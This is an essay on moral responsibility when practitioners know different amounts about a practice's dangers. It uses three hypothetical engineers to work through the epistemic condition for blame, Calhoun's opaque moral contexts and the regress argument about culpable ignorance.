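# Moral responsibility for harms when safety knowledge is unevenly distributed among practitioners

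## What makes someone blameworthy, and why does ignorance usually excuse?

Members of a profession sometimes share a practice that is dangerous to other people, and some of them tend to find this out before the rest. When the practice injures somebody, they have all done the same thing with different knowledge of the danger, and it is not obvious which of them deserve blame. Philosophers treat this as a question about moral responsibility, and ask in particular how much a person must have known, or have been able to find out, before blame is fair. Lawyers deal with much the same question when they separate negligence from recklessness. The problem arises in medicine, engineering and manufacturing, and more recently in the development of AI systems.

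An invented case helps to keep the parts of the problem separate. Three engineers, Ada, Ben and Cy, work at separate firms and use the same test procedure. Each run has a 1 in 100 chance of seriously injuring an outsider, someone who has no part in the work and never agreed to the risk. A safer procedure exists, at the cost of a week's delay. Ada has measured the risk. Ben has not, but a warning that gave the figure reached his desk and he left it unread. Cy got no warning, and none could have reached him. All three go ahead, and at each firm a run injures a passer-by. (If each engineer had made only one run, three injuries would be a one-in-a-million coincidence. The example simply stipulates them, so that no engineer comes out better through luck.)

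### Causing harm, doing wrong, deserving blame

All three engineers caused an injury, but that doesn't establish that they are to blame for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion that he had no reason to expect. He clearly caused the explosion, but he may not be to blame for it.

All three also acted wrongly, if "wrong" describes the act and not the state of mind behind it. Philosophers often use the word this way. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), John presses a wall button and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. His act is objectively wrong because it harmed her for no good reason. If he had done it to get her out of the path of a bullet, the act would not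 have been wrong and he would need no excuse. An excuse is a fact about the agent that removes or reduces the blame for a wrong act. Some people would rather say that Cy did nothing wrong. He is blameless on either description, but calling the act wrong makes it possible to ask what exactly excuses him.

A person is blameworthy if they deserve blame for a wrong. This differs from reproach, which is the act of telling someone that they did wrong. People often deserve blame that nobody voices, and the philosopher Cheshire Calhoun has argued that reproach can be appropriate even when the person is not blameworthy.

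Legal liability has its own rules. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, normally requires a culpable state of mind, but it drops the requirement for minor offences and for offences outside the Code where the legislature plainly meant liability to be absolute. Under such a statute, Cy could owe a fine without deserving any blame. Ada could deserve a lot of blame even in a country with no law against her procedure.

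### Control and awareness

Aristotle outlined the modern view of blame in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He wrote that voluntary actions earn praise and blame, while involuntary ones earn pardon and sometimes pity, and he counted what people do under compulsion or owing to ignorance as involuntary. Philosophers now usually say that a blameworthy person must meet two conditions. The control condition requires that the person acted with enough freedom, and the epistemic condition requires that the person knew, or was in a position to know, the relevant things.

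Philosophers have long disagreed about what control requires. One tradition holds that the person must have been able to do otherwise. Harry Frankfurt challenged this in 1969 with the case of Jones, who does something of his own accord while a bystander, Black, stands ready to make him do it if he wavers. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. The engineers' case does not depend on how this dispute is resolved. Nobody forced any of them, and Ben and Cy had as much freedom as Ada in choosing the fast procedure. If one is more to blame than another, it is because of what they knew or could have known.

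The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four things a person may need to be aware of to be blameworthy. The first is the act itself, under the right description. If John mistakes the button for a light switch, he knows he is pressing a button but not that he is starting a treadmill under Mary. Likewise, Cy knows he is running a test but not that he is exposing a stranger to injury.

John must also be aware of the act's moral significance. On a strict reading, he must believe that what he is doing is wrong. On a looser one, he only needs to be aware of what makes it wrong, for instance that Mary will get hurt, even if he never thinks of it as wrong.

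The third is the consequences. Some philosophers require the agent to believe that an event of exactly the kind that occurred could follow, and others require only a belief that somebody might come to harm. Many writers require only that the agent could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, even if they did not. This weaker requirement matters a great deal for Ben, who could have foreseen all of the consequences but foresaw none.

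The fourth and most disputed is the alternatives. Neil Levy holds that people deserve blame only if they believed that another course was open to them and understood what it meant. Carolina Sartorio argues instead that an agent who believes she has no alternative can still be blameworthy, provided the belief plays no part in her deliberation. Cy may well have heard of the slower procedure, but as far as he could tell, the only difference was that it took longer.

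Awareness in this sense does not require knowledge. In Gideon Rosen's example, Dorfman poisons his wife's tea with arsenic bought from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. This time the arsenic is real. Dorfman was not justified in trusting the chemist, so he did not strictly know that it was poison, but he is as blameworthy as if he had. For this reason the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* follows recent writers in treating ignorance as the lack of a true belief. Likewise, Ada would have no better excuse if her measurement were sloppy and her figure right by accident. On the more plausible view, she also does not need to be consciously thinking of the figure when she starts the run to count as aware of it. A babysitter who feeds an infant the wrong food does not escape blame merely because she forgot the infant's allergy.

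One explanation of why ignorance excuses is that it is unfair to expect people to act on reasons they do not have. If Cy had no sign of danger, asking him to accept a week's delay amounts to asking him to guess right. Levy and Rosen both argue along these lines. P. F. Strawson's 1962 paper "Freedom and Resentment" suggests a different explanation. Strawson observed that people resent an injury much more when it comes from contempt or indifference than when it is an accident, and he took blame to be largely a response to the attitude that others show. Cy's run shows no attitude towards the passer-by, whereas Ada's shows that she ranked a stranger's safety below a week of her schedule.

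### Ignorance of the facts and ignorance of the wrong

So far the ignorance has been factual, where a person does not know what their act does or risks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a pilot who starts her take-off without knowing that the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still while the aircraft is parked, is engaged. A morally ignorant person knows the facts but does not see that they make the act wrong. In another version of the treadmill story, John knows that Mary will fall and intends it, but he grew up in a society that taught him that men may hurt women who threaten their standing.

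Philosophers disagree about whether not knowing that an act is wrong excuses someone who knows the relevant facts. Rosen and Michael Zimmerman hold that blameless moral ignorance excuses just as blameless factual ignorance does. Elizabeth Harman and others reply that awareness of the features that make an act wrong is enough for blame. On her view, if John sees that he is hurting Mary, he has all the awareness that blame requires. The criminal law is closer to Harman's view, though it concerns legality rather than morality. Under the *Model Penal Code*, not knowing that one's conduct is an offence is normally no defence. The narrow exceptions include cases where the authorities never made the law available or where the defendant reasonably relied on an official statement of the law that turned out to be wrong.

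Safety knowledge, meaning knowledge that a practice carries a serious risk to others and of how to reduce it, involves moral judgment as well as facts. Ada can learn from her measurement that the risk is 1 in 100, but not that this is too much to impose on a stranger to save a week. Over a hundred runs, the safer procedure would take an extra hundred weeks and prevent one serious injury on average. An engineer might look at those numbers, perhaps after years among colleagues who shrug at them, and sincerely think that preventing the injury isn't worth the time. She would have half of what she needs, because she would know that the practice is dangerous but fail to see that the risk is unacceptable. A warning can supply the first half, as Ben's would have done, but the second is harder to put in a memo, and a profession can lack it even when every member has read the figures.

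### Recklessness and negligence

A reckless person notices an unjustified risk and runs it anyway, while a negligent person runs one they should have noticed but did not. The *Model Penal Code* makes the same distinction between someone who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and someone who should be aware of such a risk but is not. In both cases, the lapse must be gross compared with what a law-abiding or reasonable person would do in that situation. Ada's own opinion that the risk was worth running would therefore not settle whether it was justifiable.

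Ada is reckless, then, but on a single run she does not injure anyone *knowingly*, because the Code reserves that word for results that the agent takes to be practically certain. The distinction is less clear over many runs. If each run has a 1 in 100 chance of injuring someone, the chance of at least one injury passes one half at the 69th run and is above 99 per cent over 500 runs. An engineer who signs off on a 500-run programme can be practically certain that somebody will get hurt, although she could say of each run that it would probably be fine.

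Civil law requires less for conduct to count as negligent. The American Law Institute's restatement of US tort law, excerpted in H2O's open casebook chapter *Breach of Duty*, defines negligence as a failure to take reasonable care. The main factors are how likely the foreseeable harm is, how severe it would be, and how burdensome the precautions are. On the figures given, the precaution takes a week and guards against a small but real chance of serious injury. Most people would conclude that anyone who could have seen the risk should have taken the precaution. Criminal courts usually require more because, as H2O also notes, punishing people for what they should have been aware of risks injustice. Ben could therefore lose a civil suit without being guilty of a crime.

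### The ordinary verdicts

Most people would say that Ada is blameworthy, Ben less so, and Cy not at all. Some evidence for this comes from *Sorting Guilty Minds* (2011), in which Francis Shen and colleagues gave American adults short stories about a man who causes harm, for example by dropping planks on a bike trail, and varied only his state of mind. On a scale from 0 to 9, participants punished negligent harm more than blameless harm, and reckless harm more than negligent harm. Other participants showed the same pattern when asked about blame instead of punishment.

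However, people often misidentify cases in the middle of the scale. Even with the legal definitions in front of them, participants correctly identified 88 per cent of the blameless cases but only 48 per cent of the negligent and 40 per cent of the reckless ones, where guessing would have given 20 per cent. *Modeling guilty minds*, a later preprint, had 212 people infer a smuggler's state of mind from his circumstances and concluded that laypeople can systematically tell the categories apart. So the ranking of Ada above Ben has support, though in a real case people may well disagree about whether someone is more like Ada or Ben.

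The most direct evidence on Ben and Cy comes from *The importance of epistemic intentions in ascription of responsibility* (Kovacevic, Bonalumi and Heintz, 2024). Participants held an agent less responsible when he had no opportunity to learn of the harm than when he had one and deliberately passed it up. The study found no significant difference between the agent who passed it up and the agent who knew all along. In a further experiment, participants held the ignorant agent less responsible when finding out would have taken real effort than when it would have been easy. Kovacevic and colleagues' explanation is that people ask whether somebody with a minimum of concern for others would have looked. This fits Cy well. It fits Ben only if he chose not to know, and letting a warning sink to the bottom of a pile is not clearly a choice. Participants were also judging responsibility, which is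 not always the same as blame.

The opinions that surveys record can be wrong. Knowing about the injuries may distort people's judgment. *Dissolving the Puzzle of Resultant Moral Luck* cites extensive evidence that an event seems more predictable to people once they learn that it happened. That bias would make Ben's warning seem more urgent than it did at the time, and could even make it seem that Cy should have guessed.

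The verdict that Cy is blameless is the easiest of the three to defend, provided he really could not have known. We can seldom be sure of that with real practitioners. The verdict that Ada is blameworthy is also fairly safe, although she may plead that everyone in the field did the same, and we would still have to decide how much worse she is than peers who never measured anything.

The verdict on Ben is the one that needs an argument, because the reasons for excusing Cy seem at first to cover him too. Ben did not have the danger in mind, could not act on a figure he had never read, and bore the passer-by no ill will. One defence of blaming him appeals to incentives. A passage quoted in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* supports keeping negligence in the criminal law, within limits, because it gives people a motive to take care before they act. That is a good reason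 to penalise engineers who leave warnings unread, but it does not show that Ben *deserves* blame, since a penalty can have useful effects on other people whether or not the person penalised was at fault.

The better defence of blaming him looks to the moment when he had the warning in front of him and could have read it in a few minutes. But if he did not realise then that leaving it unread was wrong, the same excuse may apply one step earlier, and philosophers have built a regress argument on this point. Simply asserting that a reasonable engineer would have read it does not help. *Is Ignorance of Climate Change Culpable?* points out that what a reasonable person would believe is itself a normative question, and that legal scholars disagree over whether the standard should be the same for everyone or depend on the person's capacities. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements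 than others?* reports that American courts have split on a closely related question. In comparable cases about accidents that an uncommon precaution would have prevented, some found negligence and others did not.

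## What are Calhoun's transparent and opaque moral contexts?

The verdicts on Ada, Ben and Cy treated each engineer separately, but it also matters that they all followed a shared practice. A newcomer to such a field learns the fast procedure from colleagues who see nothing wrong with it, and nobody has to defend it. Calhoun's *Responsibility and Reproach* (1989) examines how settings like this affect blame, although its subject is sexism rather than engineering.

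### Ordinary people and accepted wrongs

Calhoun began with a puzzle in the feminist writing of her time. Feminists had documented so many practices that harmed or demeaned women that a great many people should have been to blame. Yet most of those involved were ordinary men and boys doing what everyone around them did, and few of their friends would have called them oppressors. For example, a man might call a professional woman "sweetheart" in a meeting and think he is being friendly. Blaming him seems harsh, but if he has an excuse, so does everyone else who talks that way, and no one can be held responsible for the harm.

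Calhoun's answer depends on the setting where the wrong takes place. In what she calls a normal moral context, the rightness or wrongness of an act is "transparent" to the people involved, though she does not mean that it is self-evident. They "share a common moral language, agree for the most part on moral rules" and reason about moral questions in similar ways, as Norlock quotes her in a review of *Moral Aims*, the 2016 collection that reprints the essay. They may still disagree about how a rule applies to a particular case. Someone who breaks a promise in such a setting can hardly claim not to have known that promises matter.

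In an abnormal moral context, only a minority has worked out that a common practice is wrong, so the man in the meeting is ignorant of something that few people around him know. Norlock writes of the "opacity" of these contexts. "Opaque" is a convenient label for them, with "transparent" for normal contexts, and it is less misleading than "abnormal", which suggests that they are rare. Krawec (2014), in *Relating Responsibly*, a prize-winning essay on Calhoun's argument, takes the view that most everyday oppressive behaviour happens in opaque contexts.

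### Why participants usually have an excuse

Calhoun argues that people who take part in an accepted but wrong practice in an opaque context are generally not blameworthy. They don't notice that anything is wrong because the practice is accepted and lacks public criticism. An ordinary upbringing is enough to lead someone to go along with it, even without a vicious character. She also thinks people can criticise their own morals only so far without help.

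One objection is that men benefited from these practices and so had a motive for not looking too closely. Calhoun replies that a self-deceived man has a motive to avoid examining what he does, while another man may simply have no motive to examine it. Where nearly everyone is ignorant, she thinks the second description is usually enough. *Should we blame wrongdoers who are merely conforming to widespread social practices?* (2019) questions whether the two states differ that much, since everyone arguably has a standing reason to reflect on their conduct. It also points out that some people do work out for themselves that an accepted practice is wrong, so excusing the rest may hold them to too low a standard, though it grants that the higher standard may be too demanding.

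Ciurria (2020), in *The Mysterious Case of the Missing Perpetrators*, judges privileged ignorance much more harshly. Drawing on the philosopher Charles Mills, Ciurria argues that white people have wilfully cultivated their ignorance of racism because it shields them from guilt, and that they could always have learned the truth. If the same holds for other socially accepted wrongs, many of the people Calhoun excuses are not innocent.

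This works better as an explanation of why a group stays ignorant than as a verdict on each of its members. Cy, like Ben, saves a week by using the fast procedure, but nobody would infer from this that Cy arranged not to know about the danger. We would need some sign that he had come across the evidence and turned away from it. Ciurria identifies one place to look for such signs. Victims often report what is happening to them, and the people who could act don't believe them. A profession that has spent years dismissing injured outsiders' complaints as the result of clumsiness is in a different position from one that has heard nothing.

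### Why reproach them anyway?

Calhoun argues that excusing people does damage in an opaque context that it does not do in a transparent one. If a passenger steps on someone's foot because the bus lurched, we can say that he couldn't help it without anyone concluding that stepping on feet is fine. But if somebody excuses the man in the meeting on the grounds that everyone talks like that, listeners who never saw a problem will hear this as permission. Other men can then offer the same excuse, and the wrong is never recognized. Calhoun adds that such excuses make the practice look unalterable, as though people could only act as their upbringing taught them.

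Reproach can teach people that the practice is wrong, give them a motive to stop, and treat them as moral agents who can rise above their conditioning. Calhoun also thinks that moral requirements come across as requirements only if people are open to reproach. The man in the meeting needs to learn that he *must* stop, and a polite remark that some women prefer to be called by their names might leave him thinking that stopping is optional. She concludes that it is sometimes reasonable to reproach people who are not blameworthy, but she doesn't claim that we always should.

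The appeal to moral agency is probably the weakest part of the case, as Calhoun's own later work helps to show. In the lectures *A Social Practice Account of Responsible Persons*, Calhoun (2024) treats being a responsible person as a lasting status that most adults have and that toddlers and cats lack. People keep this status even when they have an excuse for a particular act. On that view, we can excuse the man in the meeting without treating him like a toddler. Explaining what is wrong with "sweetheart" and expecting him to act on the explanation already treats him as a moral agent. The case for reproaching him then rests mainly on what reproach teaches and whether it gets him to change.

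### Justified, or worth doing, but not both

Calhoun therefore concludes that in an opaque context, holding people responsible can be justified or it can have a point, but not both. As Krawec reconstructs the argument, reproaching a man who could not have known better has a point, because he has something to learn, but it is not justified, because he is not to blame. Reproaching a man who did know better is justified but has little point, because he is probably already educated and motivated. Moral progress requires us to choose between the two, and Calhoun would mostly choose reproach that has a point over reproach that is justified.

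Part of the tension comes from the phrase "holding responsible", which is not neutral, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because people typically use it when blaming someone. So the first half of the dilemma is strongest when the reproach amounts to blame.

The second half of the dilemma, that there is no point in reproaching people who know better, is doubtful in any case. It fits a committed reformer who has slipped back into an old habit, but not Ada, who knows the risk and doesn't care enough to stop the test. Reproach might give her some of the motivation she lacks. Ben is a problem for the dilemma too. If he is blameworthy for leaving the warning unread, then reproaching him is justified, and it would also teach him what the warning said and give him a reason to read the next one.

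Of the three engineers, only Cy fits Calhoun's "not both". Calhoun's conclusion still covers many cases, since most people in an opaque context resemble Cy more than Ada. But it is a generalisation about the majority, and it gives no reason to be lenient with the few who knew.

### Is it fair to reproach the blameless?

Reproach is unpleasant, so using it on somebody who doesn't deserve it in order to improve other people's behaviour looks a bit like fining a careful driver to slow down the traffic. If Calhoun is recommending this, it is unfair, however well it works.

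But we can reproach a man without telling him "You should have known better", an accusation that is false of someone in Cy's position. We can say "That was wrong, and you have to stop", which is fair to anyone whose act was wrong. This also has most of the force that Calhoun wants, because it demands a change rather than suggesting one. If he carries on after being told this, the accusation that he should have known better becomes true.

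In *What's the Point of Blame?* (2014), Miranda Fricker gives the fullest account of how blame might change minds. She starts from what she takes to be the most basic form of blame, where one person wrongs another and the victim says so with feeling. In her example, you come home from a weekend away and find that the neighbours have not walked your dog, although they promised to. You accuse them. The aim of accusing them is remorse, which for Fricker is a painful recognition of the wrong one has done. If it works, the neighbours come to see the weekend more as you do. Fricker thinks the main point of blame is to bring the moral understanding of the two parties closer together in this way.

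Fricker also explains how blame can reach people who do not yet see that they had a reason to act differently. Following Bernard Williams, she calls this the proleptic use of blame, because you treat the neighbour as if he already recognised the reason. If he cares at all about having your respect, your disapproval may unsettle him, and he may start to give the reason some weight. This mechanism is very close to what Calhoun's argument needs. Fricker cites 2006 research by Alexander Czopp and colleagues as evidence that confronting people, even about racism, can make them feel bad and correct their behaviour.

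However, Fricker says that blame is appropriate only where we could reasonably have expected the person to grasp the relevant facts and their moral significance. She accepts that some people had no access to the moral ideas they needed because their culture did not yet have them. Blaming such people also fails by blame's own standard, because a correct understanding of what they did would not amount to remorse.

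For example, suppose the injured passer-by confronts Cy, who learns that he hurt a stranger by following a procedure he had no reason to doubt. He may feel terrible, like the careful lorry driver in Williams's example who runs over a child through sheer bad luck, but he would be mistaken to conclude that he was at fault. Fricker's account therefore supports Calhoun on what reproach can achieve, but only if the reproach leaves out the accusation. Fricker describes a softer alternative, in which the injured person reports how the behaviour affected them without accusing the other person. She suggests it for cases where blame would only cause resentment, but it would also suit Cy.

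Fricker also warns that blame is a form of power and that the wrong people can have it. A father who believes that his daughters should not be educated can use it to shame a daughter who wants to study. This is a particular problem in an opaque context, where most of the people who express disapproval still think that the practice is fine. Thomason (2018), reviewing *Moral Aims*, discusses Calhoun's idea that people who get morality right ahead of their society will often seem to others to be doing wrong. If Ada insisted on the slower procedure, she would probably be reproached for holding up the schedule. A profession that encouraged its members to reproach one another more would be likely to absorb the opinions of whoever they most wanted to please, and would not necessarily learn about its dangers any faster.

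### Does a different account of blame remove the dilemma?

Krawec argues that Calhoun's dilemma is false, partly by drawing on the account of blame in T. M. Scanlon's *Moral Dimensions*. On Scanlon's account, a person is blameworthy for an act if it shows something about their attitudes towards others that impairs the relations others can have with them. Blaming the person means judging that this is so and treating the relationship as changed, for instance by no longer counting them as a friend. A person can be blameworthy even if they had no control over how they came to have the attitude. A sexist joke can reveal what a man thinks of women even if nobody taught him to think otherwise. He is therefore blameworthy, and since he also has something to learn, reproaching him is justified and serves a purpose.

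This works for the man with the joke, but mostly because Calhoun and Scanlon mean different things by "blameworthy". Calhoun asks whether anyone could fairly have expected him to know better, while Scanlon asks how his attitudes affect his relations with other people. Even if no one could fairly have expected him to know better, women could still have good reason to keep their distance from him.

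Cy is blameless on Scanlon's account too, because his test run reveals nothing about his attitude to strangers. For all we know, he would gladly have waited a week if somebody had told him the figure. Reproaching him is still at most useful. Ada's run does reveal something about her attitude to strangers, as Strawson would also have said.

Krawec's second argument is that oppressive behaviour does come from a culpable flaw, because people can revise their characters by checking the values they picked up passively against the ones they hold on reflection. But Krawec also says, following the philosopher Carolyn McLeod, that nobody can do this alone. People need others who offer a different outlook and are prepared to challenge them. If so, a man who has never met such people has not had the means to revise his character, which is very nearly Calhoun's reason for excusing him. His need for such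 people also gives us a reason to speak up when we meet him.

### From moral ignorance to safety knowledge

Calhoun wrote about moral ignorance, like that of the man in the meeting, who knows which word he used but not that using it is wrong. Cy's ignorance is factual instead. He would readily agree that the risk is unacceptable, but he doesn't know he is running it.

Strictly speaking, then, Cy's field is not an abnormal context. Its members may well share a moral language and agree on the rules, but they lack a measurement. Calling the context opaque extends Calhoun's idea from ignorance about morality to ignorance about what a practice does. The extension is useful because in both cases only a few people can see that a common practice is wrong, but it changes some of her argument.

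Cy's excuse is stronger than the one Calhoun offers. Harman and others would deny that moral ignorance excuses the man in the meeting, but their objection does not apply to Cy, because he did not know the danger existed.

The case for reproaching him is weaker. He needs to learn a number, which a colleague could easily tell him. If he then switches to the safer procedure, reproach would have added only some embarrassment.

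Calhoun's worry about excuses does apply to Cy's case. Suppose an inquiry at his firm reports that he followed the usual practice and is not to blame. Engineers elsewhere could easily take this to mean that the practice is safe. The inquiry can prevent the misunderstanding by stating both that the procedure is unacceptably dangerous and that Cy had no way of knowing it. Calhoun's reformers cannot rely on this remedy, because many of their listeners would reject the claim that the practice is wrong. Engineers who doubt the figure, however, can repeat the measurement.

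However, safety knowledge also has a moral part, and Calhoun's argument applies to that part much as she wrote it. If a whole profession is unconcerned by the figure, an engineer who has read it and sees nothing wrong with the risk is in an opaque context in something like the original sense. Sending her the memo again will not help, but an angry visit from an injured passer-by might, because it could make her see what the figure means to someone who is harmed.

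It is less clear whether she also has Calhoun's excuse, which in most cases looks weaker for her than for the man in the meeting. He may need a way of thinking about women that nobody around him has. She probably already accepts, in the rest of her life, that people shouldn't endanger strangers for their own convenience, and only has to apply that rule at work.

### How a context becomes transparent

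Calhoun contrasts whole social settings, but knowledge within a profession varies from one workplace to the next. One firm may have banned the fast procedure while another still teaches it to new staff, so the moral context is transparent at the first firm and opaque at the second. An engineer who moves from the first to the second takes her knowledge with her, so she does not have her new colleagues' excuse. To judge any one person, we need to ask what that person was in a position to know, and the average level of knowledge in the field is only a rough guide.

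A context can also remain between opaque and transparent when many people doubt a practice but their doubts aren't common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Most engineers in a field might privately suspect that the fast procedure is dangerous while each assumes that the rest are happy with it. They can no longer claim they had no idea of the danger, but nobody raises it because nobody wants to be the only one objecting. One announcement at a conference could change this more effectively than many private warnings, because everyone in the room would see that everyone else had heard it.

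In *Moral Accountability and Social Norms*, Van Schoelandt (2018) argues that resentment is fitting only where people can reasonably expect each other to recognise the demand in question. Whether they can is hard to judge while a norm is changing. His example is the philosopher Rebecca Tuvel, whose 2017 article was fiercely criticised, partly because it mentioned Caitlyn Jenner's former name in a parenthesis. He finds it highly plausible that Tuvel, whose work supports transgender people, did not realise exactly what a very new norm required of her, even though she belonged to the community that was adopting it.

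New safety rules are likely to produce similar cases. An engineer may have heard that the fast procedure might be unsafe without realising that the warning covers the shortened version she uses. On Van Schoelandt's view, resenting her would be a mistake before she could reasonably be expected to recognise the new demand, but that is no reason to delay telling her about it.

The same change can happen to one engineer. Suppose that Cy uses the fast procedure in the same way for a year while news of the risk spreads. In January only another firm knows the risk figure, and it keeps the figure confidential, so Cy is in the position he had in the original example. In March a trade association sends a warning to every engineer in the field, and Cy leaves his unread, which puts him in Ben's position. In June he takes a refresher course where the instructor goes through the figure, but he returns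 to the fast procedure because he is behind schedule, which puts him in Ada's position.

An inquiry therefore needs the date of each run as well as the engineer's name. Hindsight may lead its members to judge Cy's conduct in February too harshly, but they may also judge his conduct in April too leniently. He knew no more about the risk in April than in February, but by April the disclosure had reached him and he could have known.

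## When is a practitioner to blame for not knowing?

Ben could have known about the danger, because a warning had reached his desk and he had left it unread. Being able to know is not enough for blame, because people are not at fault whenever they miss a fact they could have found out. Rosen (1999), in *Responsibility and Moral Ignorance*, describes a walker called Ed who strays onto private land that has no signs. Ed's backpack contains a map of the local property lines, but he doesn't know this. He could learn that he is trespassing by opening the pack, but he has no reason to think there is a map in it, so his ignorance is not his fault. He could also have checked the boundaries at the municipal office before he set out, but nobody expects that of walkers.

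Unlike Ed, Ben knew there was something to read, but he didn't know what it said. It is surprisingly hard to explain why leaving it unread should make him to blame for his ignorance. Zimmerman and Rosen set a standard for blame so strict that it would excuse Ben, most of his colleagues and possibly Ada.

### The regress argument

Zimmerman published the argument in 1997, and Rosen and Levy later defended versions of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy breaks it down into four theses:

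1. A person who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame for the act only if they are to blame for the ignorance.
2. They are to blame for the ignorance only if it came from something they did, or failed to do, in full awareness.
3. Full awareness means consciously believing at the time that the act is wrong, all things considered.
4. The first two theses hold for moral ignorance as well as factual ignorance.

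The second thesis relies on the idea that people cannot choose their beliefs. Ben can decide to open an envelope, but he can't decide to believe that his test procedure is dangerous. If he is to blame for lacking that belief, it must be because of an earlier act or omission that left him unaware that what he went on to do was wrong. The philosopher Holly Smith called these "benighting acts". For example, John, who started the treadmill under Mary, might have thrown away the instruction booklet or walked past a sign above the button.

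But the same conditions apply to a benighting act as to any other act. If John had no idea that he ought to keep the booklet, he has an excuse for throwing it away, unless he is to blame for having no idea. We then have to look further back, and we can stop only when we find something he did while consciously thinking that he shouldn't. Philosophers call this clear-eyed akrasia, from the Greek term for acting against one's own better judgment.

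When Ben starts the run, he doesn't know that it is dangerous, because he left the warning unread. Suppose he took it for a routine circular and meant to read it on Friday. Then he saw nothing wrong with leaving it, and we have to ask why he took it for a circular. Perhaps he had skipped the session where his firm explained how it marks urgent notices, because he sincerely thought it would be a waste of an afternoon. He never did anything that he believed to be wrong, so on this argument he is not to blame for the injury.

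The argument doesn't excuse everyone who acts in ignorance. FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, discusses a doctor who orders a transfusion of the wrong blood type. Suppose she often forgets to double-check charts and knows she should ask a colleague to back her up, but is too embarrassed to ask. She is to blame for the transfusion even though she thought the blood type was right, because her mistake resulted from knowingly skipping a precaution.

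### How few people it leaves to blame

Zimmerman and Levy think that histories like the doctor's are rare, because people seldom pass up a chance to inform themselves while consciously judging that they ought to take it. They are more likely to tell themselves that it can wait. Rosen argues that we couldn't identify such cases with confidence. It is hard to tell, even in one's own case, whether a person who breaks a resolution still believed in it at that moment or had just talked himself out of it.

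FitzPatrick thinks that Rosen exaggerates how hard it is to tell whether someone acted against their better judgment, and he is probably right. People may feel guilty at the time, admit afterwards that they knew better, or try to hide what they did. Inquiries routinely rely on such evidence, though it can mislead. Eric Poehlman, who altered research data at the University of Vermont, claimed in court that it had come to seem the right thing to do because people in his lab depended on grants for their salaries. He hid what he did, but perhaps only because he knew that others would object. The more serious problem is that clear-eyed akrasia, or knowingly acting against one's better judgment, is rare, so many people whom we blame may be blameless.

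The fourth thesis extends the excuse to people who know all the facts. Rosen's example is a Sumerian lord who trades in slaves at a time when nobody objects to slavery on principle. The lord would have needed to be a moral genius to see that slavery was wrong, so Rosen thinks we should condemn the lord's actions without blaming him for them.

Rosen even applies the argument to people who know they are doing wrong. He imagines Bonnie, who elbows a parent with two children out of the way and takes their taxi. She later says she knew she had no right to it but didn't much care. Rosen suggests that not caring is itself a kind of ignorance, because Bonnie fails to see how much other people's rights matter. He calls this step "highly tendentious", but if it is right, Ada may have an excuse too. She knows each run has a 1 in 100 chance of injuring someone, but if she sincerely thinks saving a week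 is worth it, she is ignorant of how much a stranger's safety should count.

Most philosophers take these results as evidence that at least one of the theses is false. Zimmerman and Rosen would rather give up our ordinary judgments. Either way, we have to answer their argument, because it starts from the same idea that excuses Cy, namely that it is unfair to expect people to act on reasons they do not have.

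### Unspoken beliefs and doubts

Those who reply most cautiously dispute only how much awareness blame requires. Ishtiyaque Haji gives the example of Tara, who drinks a third gin and tonic. She believes it is wrong to get drunk, though she isn't consciously thinking about it, and Haji holds that this belief can be enough to make her blameworthy. Ben may well have believed that he ought to read safety warnings, also without consciously thinking about it.

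According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Levy holds that we can only expect people to do what they could work out by explicit reasoning, and that nobody can reason explicitly from a belief they aren't thinking about. This seems too strict a condition for blame. An engineer who cuts the power before opening a panel rarely thinks about why, yet she does it because she knows that live panels can kill people. If beliefs people aren't thinking about can guide careful work, it is not obvious why they can't also make careless work blameworthy.

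In "Don't Know, Don't Kill" (2007), Alexander Guerrero argues that acting despite a doubt can be enough to make someone blameworthy. On his view, someone who knows that they don't know whether animals matter morally, and eats meat anyway, is to blame for eating it. This can be true even if their uncertainty is not their fault, so Guerrero also denies that blame for an ignorant act must come from blame for the ignorance. He relies on a principle of caution, which the paper's title summarizes.

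Suppose Ben reads the heading of the warning, gives it a 10 per cent chance of being right and puts it aside with 200 runs ahead of him. If the warning is right, each run has a 1 in 100 chance of injuring someone. The expected number of injuries is therefore 0.1 × 0.01 × 200, or 0.2, and reading the warning and checking its figures would take him an hour. An engineer who received ten such warnings, one of them correct, would spend ten hours reading and learn how to prevent two injuries. Preventing them would also mean 200 weeks of delay, but that delay comes from the safer procedure itself, and the reading adds almost nothing to it. Ben can't do this calculation, because he hasn't seen the 1 in 100 figure. But he suspects that a test he is about to run 200 times may injure people, and that should be enough for him to see that the warning is worth an hour of his time.

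Doubt is a weaker reason to stop work than to make inquiries. Suppose Cy hears a rumour of the danger, also gives it a 10 per cent chance of being true, and has no way to check it. Each run then carries 0.001 expected injuries. Switching to the safer procedure would delay work by 1,000 weeks for each injury prevented, compared with 100 weeks if he knew the rumour was true. Reasonable people could disagree about whether Cy should switch, but hardly about whether Ben should read.

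A defender of the regress argument can reply that Ben also needs to realise that doubt calls for caution. If he thinks a 10 per cent chance is nothing to worry about, he is ignorant of the need for caution too, and the regress starts again. This reply is less convincing because people generally seem to know that doubt calls for caution. Ben would presumably have his brakes checked if he thought there was a 10 per cent chance that they were faulty. The bigger limitation of Guerrero's principle is that it only covers people who have doubts, so it does not apply to Ben if he took the warning for a routine circular and never thought about it again.

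### Laziness, complacency and other vices

FitzPatrick's own reply concerns people who never doubted themselves. His example is Mr Potter, the ruthless businessman in the film *It's a Wonderful Life*, who ruins poor families but believes his aggressive methods are permissible. Potter may never have refused to examine his views while thinking that he ought to. But he is well educated, he has lived for years in the same town as people who disagree with him, and he dismisses their arguments as "socialist" without considering them.

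FitzPatrick argues that ignorance is culpable if the person could reasonably have been expected to avoid or correct it, given their abilities and opportunities, but failed to do so because of weakness of will or a vice such as arrogance, laziness or incuriosity. He therefore rejects the thesis that culpable ignorance must trace back to an act the person knew was wrong. Potter can be to blame for his ignorance because he lazily brushed an argument aside, even though he saw nothing wrong with doing so.

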